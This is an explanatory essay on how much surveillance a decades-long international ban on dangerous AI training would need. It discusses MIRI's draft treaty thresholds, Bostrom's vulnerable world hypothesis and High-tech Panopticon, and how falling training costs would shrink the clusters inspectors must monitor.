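# The surveillance needed to police small-scale illicit AI training over decades

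## What a decades-long ban on dangerous AI training would have to police

A decades-long ban on dangerous AI training is a proposed international prohibition on building artificial intelligence (AI) models above a certain scale until people know how to build them safely. Its supporters mainly fear artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Enforcing the ban would require detecting violations, and the amount of surveillance needed depends mostly on how much hardware a violator needs, which is currently a great deal.

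Much of the detailed thinking about enforcement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with commentary. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* covers similar ground for general readers on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both works support the ban and describe their specifics as guesses, so their estimates of how easy enforcement would be deserve some caution.

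### Training, inference and chips

A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into ChatGPT. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times 10^22. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

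Developers do this work on specialised AI chips, which, according to If Anyone Builds It, are typically tens to thousands of times faster at it than a standard computer's processor. One of the most common in 2025 was Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home. The H100 is now used as a unit of computing speed, so a machine rated at 16 H100-equivalents computes as fast as 16 H100s. The largest data centres of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and training a leading model on them took months.

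Most proposals target training because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Once a dangerous model exists, people can copy it and run it on machines that nobody would think to inspect. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to come before anyone trains such a model, since governments would otherwise have to police inference too, by more invasive means. Training is also easier to recognise. With 2025 methods, chips exchange data at much higher rates during training than during inference, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips, which would let the owner run models but barely train them.

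The drafters concede a weakness in focusing on training. Some newer models gain ability by using more computation on each answer, and the more that matters, the less a limit on training achieves.

### Who wants a halt, and why for decades

The main reason for a long halt is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough, and they would prefer an agreement that can last. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They add that concentration of power and mass unemployment would probably take years to address even if alignment were solved quickly.

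Some supporters, including Yudkowsky, also want time to raise human intelligence biologically, and others have hoped for software emulations of human brains, on the theory that more capable researchers could then solve alignment. MIRI's draft is based on other grounds, and it would allow restrictions on connectomics (the mapping of brain wiring) and brain-inspired AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The ban could therefore restrict work toward brain emulation, which some hoped would help end it.

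A short pause would be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. The drafters answer that early systems may not be good enough at it, or trustworthy enough, and that nobody should be confident either way. The length of the ban affects enforcement because a three-year ban could concentrate on the hardware that matters now, while a thirty-year ban would have to cover whatever hardware is enough for dangerous training by the end of it.

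As of early December 2026, no government has adopted a halt, but Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) described bills to ban superintelligence in both the US and the UK. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled his own on 23 September, as Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). According to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and set prison terms of up to 20 years. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do. That definition may suit a statute, but inspectors would also need signs they could detect before such a system exists.

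Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wants much less than a decades-long ban. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability. In a sequel on 30 November, he urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wants the government to have power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain. He regards a general halt as hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic's first step is a trial wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost lost for words at this. He had already compared the industry to a car that ought to stop because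 it is driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

The two camps' proposals differ more in enforcement than their dispute over days suggests. Amodei's rules would bind companies at or near the frontier, which regulators can list by name, but a halt has to bind everyone with enough chips, including people unknown to regulators.

Governments are pursuing narrower measures. The Business Times reports that US lawmakers are negotiating whether to put closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad into a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. Such tracking would be one component of a ban. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states in late November for a multilateral framework on AI risks by next year, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

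### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would join. The draft limits training by the amount of computation used because, as Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and computation is the best available proxy for them.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training runs outright, apart from specific carve-outs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
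- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must get approval first, hand over their code, give inspectors supervised access to their data and use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- Further training of a model that already exists, known as post-training, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

The lower ceiling exists because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly. The coalition could not stop people from using those models, but it could try to limit how much people improved them.

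No one can tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run uses, so the draft also regulates chips. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The rule covers chips in one place, chips networked to work together, and chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. States would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward.

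The draft would also restrict research that makes training much cheaper, spreads it over unmonitored sites or improves AI chips. The coalition would decide which of this work to ban and which only to control. A state that suspects a hidden site could request a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. The US and China would both have to agree, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

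The 16-chip line is a compromise. Assuming chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, the drafters calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the reporting rule by reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 and break the ban. The table below extends this arithmetic to larger clusters and to the post-training ceiling. Its last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of each size are to find.

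| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

(The larger rows are optimistic for the violator, since big clusters lose some efficiency to coordination.)

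The post-training ceiling is much weaker than the main ban, because a legal, undeclared set of 16 chips could exceed it in about ten weeks. The main ban is vulnerable to clusters of the sizes in the table's middle rows. A hundred H100s cost around $3 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and some individuals could afford, and they could finish a banned run in four months. The drafters themselves doubt that states would find a cluster that small, so they rely on the research restrictions to keep runs of that size harmless. If training methods improve anyway, smaller runs will become dangerous and the search will have to cover smaller clusters.

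### Surveillance intensity

"More surveillance" can mean several different things, and a ban could be heavy in one respect and light in another. Surveillance intensity, a working measure rather than an established term, has four parts:

- how many people and machines the authorities watch;
- how often they look;
- how deeply they look, from knowing where a chip is, through measuring its power use, to reading the code and data on it;
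- what interception rate they need, meaning the share of illicit attempts they must stop before those attempts succeed.

The last part drives the other three. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, a standard that efforts to prevent new nuclear powers have never met. If violators make ten attempts in total and the authorities have the same independent chance of stopping each one, the authorities need an interception rate of about 99 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. With ten attempts every year for thirty years, the same chance of stopping them all requires a rate of about 99.96 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world argument is a general case for policing at roughly that standard.

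These figures are too strict for the ban as MIRI drafted it, because a training run can break the limit and still fall far short of superintelligence. The drafters set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect training below that level to be dangerous with current methods, so the authorities could miss some violations without disaster. How many they could miss depends on the gap between the limit and the compute needed for superintelligence, which shrinks as methods improve.

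Two cases mark the ends of the range. Their totals are round figures for illustration, not counts.

In the first case, dangerous training needs a very large data centre, and the world has only a few hundred of them. Most of the people affected by the monitoring work at those sites. Monitoring has to be constant, because a site with 100,000 chips could cross the banned threshold in an afternoon, and quarterly visits would be useless. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to check that the owner described them truthfully. This is intrusive for the companies but barely noticeable to anyone else. A very high interception rate seems plausible here, because *If Anyone Builds It* is probably right that buildings with the power demand of a small city are hard to hide from satellites.

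In the second case, a few good machines in a private house or a small office are enough, and millions of such machines exist. Each one is slow, so the authorities could check it less often, and an annual check would in principle catch a run that takes two years. But checking a million machines once a year means about 2,700 checks a day, and many of the owners will be playing games, editing film or doing science. To tell those uses apart from training, inspectors would have to look at what the machine is doing, inside somebody's home, with no reason to suspect that person.

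MIRI's draft is much closer to the first case, and its drafters intend to keep it there. They argue that the powers it creates pose less of an authoritarian risk than an unchecked race to superintelligence, but they do not extend that defence to monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer machines, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

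## The vulnerable world argument for preventive surveillance

MIRI's drafters do not propose monitoring home computers. The best-known argument for doing so, and for much broader surveillance, comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about dangerous technology in general and mentions AI only briefly as a possible source of catastrophe. Whether his argument supports policing small-scale training depends on how and why people train models.

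### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful.

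Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

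Szilard would have tried secrecy first. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had then closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have speculated together about the reason until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently.

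Confiscating the materials would work no better, because glass and metal are everywhere. Once bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might ban glass, execute people on the spot for possessing it, pay informers and raid homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's name for the present world order is the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features:

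- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are involved.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power and other ordinary interests, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

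Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. According to Bostrom, 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a smaller disaster would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance.

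Bostrom then sorts vulnerabilities by how the catastrophe comes about:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation with it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, as they might if whoever launched a nuclear attack first would survive it.
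- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm set it off. The name refers to a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Whether a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the project produces one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If it produces a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years.

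### Why milder measures fail

Deterrence cannot deal with a Type-1 vulnerability because members of the apocalyptic residual will act even if they are certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Secrecy is at best a temporary solution, since others can rediscover what a government suppresses. Controlling materials works well when an ingredient is rare, like enriched uranium, but not when every household already has it at the time of the discovery.

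Reducing the number of willing attackers does surprisingly little to lower the risk that a new technology will be used to devastate civilization. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers that would take, and it might be one or ten thousand. Halving the group averts the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If that number is equally likely to fall within any tenfold range between one and ten thousand, the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would cut the risk, which he calls Type-1, by 5 or 10 per cent.

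Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He instead favours slowing particular dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. A ban on large AI training runs is a restriction of this kind. But he warns that such restrictions alone do not solve a vulnerability that persists for a long time while protection remains much harder than destruction. A ban that lasted decades without a solution to alignment would face this problem.

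The remaining option is policing that can stop nearly every attempt beforehand, together with global governance strong enough to make every state carry it out. Bostrom writes that in the case of the pathogen it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", one of several deliberately Orwellian names in his example. (The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.) Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If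 something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

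Bostrom calculates that if the cost of all this fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the entire world population for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019 or when it might become that cheap, although people sometimes repeat the $140 figure as if it were the actual price. He adds that the system would plausibly save money overall at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes, but this assumes that it works as intended.

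He also discusses a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. That would be much cheaper but would work only if the authorities could tell in advance who belonged on the list.

Bostrom claims less than his readers often suppose. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh them. He concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world gives a reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, omitted this condition from its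 headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. In the article, Bostrom objects that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

### Does cheap AI training fit?

Bostrom's case for watching individuals does not apply to superintelligence as long as building it requires a very large data centre. In a footnote, he classes a race to superintelligence as Type-2a, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing the lead to somebody less careful. A state does little to prevent such a race by surveilling its own citizens, and Bostrom thinks this surveillance could just as easily make conflict between states worse. Preventing the race would instead take an agreement between governments, such as the one MIRI proposes.

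If training needed less compute, the type of vulnerability would change. Suppose that 10^24 FLOP became enough to build a superintelligence, and that MIRI's drafters are right that nobody could control it. A small company could then build one within months, and one success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This case closely resembles the pathogen that five people can make in a year. The main difference is that people who train models expect a profit, a scientific result or a useful assistant, and hardly any of them are trying to destroy civilization.

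This is why accidental catastrophe matters so much here. Bostrom calls Type-0 the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. Strictly, cheap AI training under a ban would not be Type-0, because he reserves that label for bad luck in which the key actors would go ahead even if they were properly coordinated, and a ban means that governments have already coordinated against going ahead. It would be a mixture, in which the means were as widespread as in Type-1, the motives were as ordinary as in Type-2, and the person who caused the disaster did not foresee it.

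So the authorities would have to stop everyone who could train a dangerous model and who either doubted the danger or thought they could handle it. That is probably far more than one person in a million, and it would include competent people. Bostrom's example of expert error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

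The risk grows with the number of people who can act, even if nearly all of them judge correctly. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take an action alone, somebody probably will, however unwise it is. If a thousand groups could each train a dangerous model, and each independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of deciding against it, the chance that all of them would hold back would be less than 1 per cent.

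Bostrom's focus on the apocalyptic residual tends to hide the fact that most people who expect to gain from training a model can be deterred. A company director who doubts the danger of superintelligence still does not want to go to prison, and some doubters would change their minds if the evidence improved. Ordinary law enforcement, with a decent chance of detection and heavy penalties, should therefore prevent a large share of the attempts. Some people would still try, because they expected to escape detection or expected a superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court. But the case for monitoring everyone in real time is weaker against a deterrable majority than against people who accept their own destruction.

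Bostrom says that the feasibility of intercepting an act depends on how long it takes, how observable it is, and whether the authorities can distinguish it from behaviour they do not want to prohibit. For AI training, some of these factors make interception easier and others make it harder.

Training on small hardware is slow, so periodic checks might be enough to catch it, while the bomb-makers in Bostrom's argument would require constant watching. This advantage shrinks as methods improve and training runs get shorter.

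Small-scale training is also hard to observe by watching people. Bostrom points out that his Panopticon would not need to break encryption, since the cameras would capture everything people typed and everything on their screens. But someone who starts a training run types a few commands and leaves the machine running for months. The tag would have to record the few minutes of preparation, and the software would have to recognize what the code on the screen does. Monitoring the machines would probably catch more training runs than monitoring their owners.

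Telling dangerous training apart from permitted work looks like the hardest problem. People train small models all the time for legitimate purposes, and MIRI's draft would let them continue, whereas nobody has an innocent reason to culture a pathogen that kills billions. A training run that crossed the legal limit would look no different on camera, because the limit is on the total computation, which builds up inside the machine.

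Public opinion is a further difficulty. Bostrom says his argument supports the capacity to suppress activities that a very large supermajority of the population strongly disapproves of, which currently includes blowing up a city but not training an AI model. He thinks a few ruined cities would quickly create support for extreme measures in the "easy nukes" case, but that a danger without such incontrovertible evidence might never produce the will to act. If the first uncontrolled superintelligence were also the last, there might be no such disaster to serve as a warning.

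### Objections and replies

A planet can be vulnerable without its inhabitants having any idea of it, as Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates with an imaginary world. Its air is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there, and it would seem absurd until somebody understood the chemistry. After that, a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide to get more oxygen. (Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, says he has not done detailed calculations.)

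Nielsen uses such examples to take the hypothesis seriously, but he points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and how they interact. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would show that one exists, but not that its discovery was nearly inevitable. Nielsen suggests comparing the hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a continuum between the two, and thinks that what we know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can make a position on it more or less plausible.

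This matters less for AI than for the hypothesis in general. Somebody deciding whether to police small-scale training needs to know how much computation a dangerous model requires and how fast that amount is falling, not what other inventions are in the urn. Researchers can at least collect evidence on both questions. Nielsen thinks people should judge the hypothesis on its own merits before considering superintelligence.

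Optimists about technology would rather develop defences than rely on surveillance. Vaccines and better masks could limit the harm from an engineered pathogen, and if most dangerous inventions have a matching defence, faster research should shorten the time between a danger appearing and its defence becoming available. Deployment is the weak point, because a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time to stop an attack that may need to succeed only once. For AI, the obvious defence is an aligned system strong enough to contain a rogue one, but building it would probably take the kind of training that the ban forbids. People who believe such a defence is within reach therefore have a reason to oppose the ban itself, whatever they think of surveillance.

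*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 paper by the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković, proposes two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. One is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. He compares this to car repair, where a good mechanic can know which groups of parts tend to fail without knowing every part in detail. He accepts that the map would be extremely complex, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. Mapping would do little to identify superintelligence as a danger, because many people already worry about it. It could be more useful for working out which lines of research would make training much cheaper, a judgement that MIRI's proposed research restrictions depend on.

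Ćirković also thinks Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a fixed quantity. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the real residual, much as it does Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Expanding surveillance could then create more of the people it was meant to catch, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

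The evidence for this "Ye Wenjie effect" is thin, consisting of a novel and some general scholarship on totalitarian societies. But the size of the effect matters once the police stop most attempts, because the expected number of successes is then proportional to the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts doubles the expected successes unless the police improve. Bostrom's arithmetic about halving the residual might suggest that the size hardly matters, but it describes a world without effective policing. Ćirković's worry therefore applies most strongly to the policing system that Bostrom describes. An AI ban could provoke defiance with much less than totalitarian cruelty, because the people it antagonised would include hobbyists and researchers who already knew how to train models.

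Ćirković nonetheless defends Bostrom against critics who read him as simply favouring repression. He takes Bostrom's argument to support stronger measures for larger threats, and a Panopticon only if the world turned out to be unlucky enough to need one.

Another objection is that a government able to prevent catastrophes may not use its power to do so. States regularly fail to solve easier problems, often because a small, organised group benefits from the failure, and a government that could watch everybody might put its own survival first. It would also have a motive to develop dangerous technology itself, to stay ahead of the people it watched. That motive is very direct for AI, because the Panopticon depends on AI to interpret the feeds. Older models might be good enough for much of that work, but an enforcement agency could always argue that it needed a better one than the ban allowed.

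Bostrom concedes that "turnkey totalitarianism" is a real risk. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk overall by pre-empting a worse one built in a panic, and that even some net increase in the risk might be worth accepting. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to approve the system before it could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

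Nielsen takes a similar idea further and asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would preserve present freedoms while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most systems have had little outside oversight, little competition and few checks by people with different motives. His proposal is a research programme more than a design. For home training, it would still need a way to tell forbidden runs from permitted ones, even if everybody trusted the people running it.

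There is also disagreement about when to build surveillance capacity. Bostrom argues that governments may need the capacity for intense surveillance before a specific danger appears, because it would take many years to set up and a discovery could leave only hours or days to respond. He suggests building it and keeping it mostly switched off. AI seems to offer more notice, since the computation needed for a given capability has been falling over years and governments can follow the trend. A sudden breakthrough in training methods or the posting of a dangerous model online would remove that notice. Even with notice, negotiation could use up the available time. Bostrom points out that the Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort, although both accepted that the nuclear threat was real.

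## How cheaper training widens the search

The 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft protects people only while a dangerous model takes at least 10^24 FLOP to train. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given AI capability each year. To keep the same protection, the authorities would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

### The scaling rule

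Suppose that training a dangerous model takes D FLOP, that each chip does s useful FLOP per second, and that a violator will wait T seconds for the result. The smallest cluster that could do the job then has

N = D / (s × T)

chips. If D falls by a factor g each year while s and T stay the same, N falls by the same factor. Scher and colleagues state the rule for g = 3: the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls threefold every year. After ten years at that rate, one chip could do what takes 59,000 chips today.

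### Estimates of g

Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they infer it from models whose training compute is often a guess, using tests of ability that go out of date within a few years.

The most quoted figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the result as a halving every 8.4 months across 231 models. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, so it left out gains from post-training.

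Ho's later estimates depend heavily on the method. In 2025 he and other colleagues got 6× a year from their preferred statistical model, about 10× from comparing similar models directly, and 20× from a simpler regression. Later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess was about 10× a year for all training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 50×. He added that his answer might vary from day to day.

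The highest of the prominent estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters. Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten standard tests. For each score, he measured how fast the size of the smallest training run to reach it fell over time. The median fall was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data came to 57×, which he rounded to 60×. His own guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

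The method is noisy. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the rates for individual scores run from about 2× to about 30,000×. One commenter blamed two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, but Scher removed them and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×. The commenter accepted this but still argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Even so, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13× for the following year, much closer to Scher's figure than to the older 3×.

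Other summaries are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3× to 60×.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure is for catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, the fall in the cost of reaching a capability for the first time, is probably slower. People who are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of a language model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the original training compute.

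Catch-up rates apply to a ban if models built before it are already dangerous, or nearly so. If a dangerous model would have to surpass every model built before the ban, a violator would have no dangerous model to copy, and the lower frontier rate would be the better estimate.

Some recent evidence also suggests that progress at a fixed budget is uneven across abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores attainable for a given pre-training budget. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with errors below 2 per cent. The attainable score kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with g = 60 for every ability, although scores would also look stable on a test where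 many models were already near the maximum.

### How far a research ban might lower g

All these estimates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and trained ever larger models. A ban would restrict both, so g should fall.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. If most of them complied, much of the effort behind g would disappear. The authorities would need some way to check that they had complied. The remaining researchers would probably achieve less over time. Tadepalli assumes that each improvement takes more research than the last, since developers have already used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

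The limit on training size could matter as much as the limit on research. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, much of what looks like a stream of new ideas comes from applying a few good ideas to larger and larger runs. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the results imply progress of about 2.2× a year, but the largest runs in the experiment were 100,000 times smaller.

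*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once training compute stops growing, however good the algorithms are. It also suggests that a long limit on compute might lead researchers to make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. That would make enforcement harder, because the same improvements would help someone training on a few hidden chips.

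Other kinds of progress might continue under a ban. Ho attributes most of the recent gains to better data. MIRI's draft would control data selection and generation, but many businesses clean and label data for ordinary reasons. A single discovery could also make up for years of slow progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by 7.2×, about two years' worth of progress at g = 3. Unlike smooth progress, such a discovery might give no warning that the monitored size needed lowering.

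AI systems that do research could raise g above its historical rate. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress became self-sustaining with no additional chips or human researchers in 49 per cent of cases, and the speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. He calibrated the simulations on AI development without a ban, so they are weak evidence about a world in which governments had stopped that work early.

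No government has ever banned this kind of research, so there is no data for estimating g under a ban. The next calculation uses guesses of 1.5 for a ban that works fairly well and 1.1 for one that works very well.

### From sixteen chips to one

The drafters' estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP is based on low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic at 50 per cent utilization. The danger level is the amount of training that produces a dangerous model with the methods available when the ban begins, and is assumed here, purely for illustration, to be 10^24 FLOP.

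One H100 could complete the training run in the same two years once the compute requirement had fallen 16-fold. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 16 / ln g years, or about 2.5 years if g is 3, 7 years if g is 1.5, and 29 years if g is 1.1. The table shows the same calculation for other danger levels and for Scher's guess of g = 20.

| Danger level when the ban begins | g = 20 | g = 3 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.1 |
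|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 months | 5 months | 1.2 years | 5 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 11 months | 2.5 years | 7 years | 29 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 8 years | 22 years | 94 years |

The danger level is at least as uncertain as g. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The largest training runs of 2025 were roughly the size in the bottom row and did not cause a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the danger level was higher than 10^24 at the time. But a run of any given size produces a more capable model as methods improve, so the danger level may be much lower by the time a ban begins. Barnett would also count a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or if somebody could modify it into one, which lowers the level further.

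The dates are probably somewhat early, because the formula includes only arithmetic speed. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, too little for the largest current models, and training a model that does not fit in memory is much slower. The memory limit would matter less if more efficient future models were also smaller.

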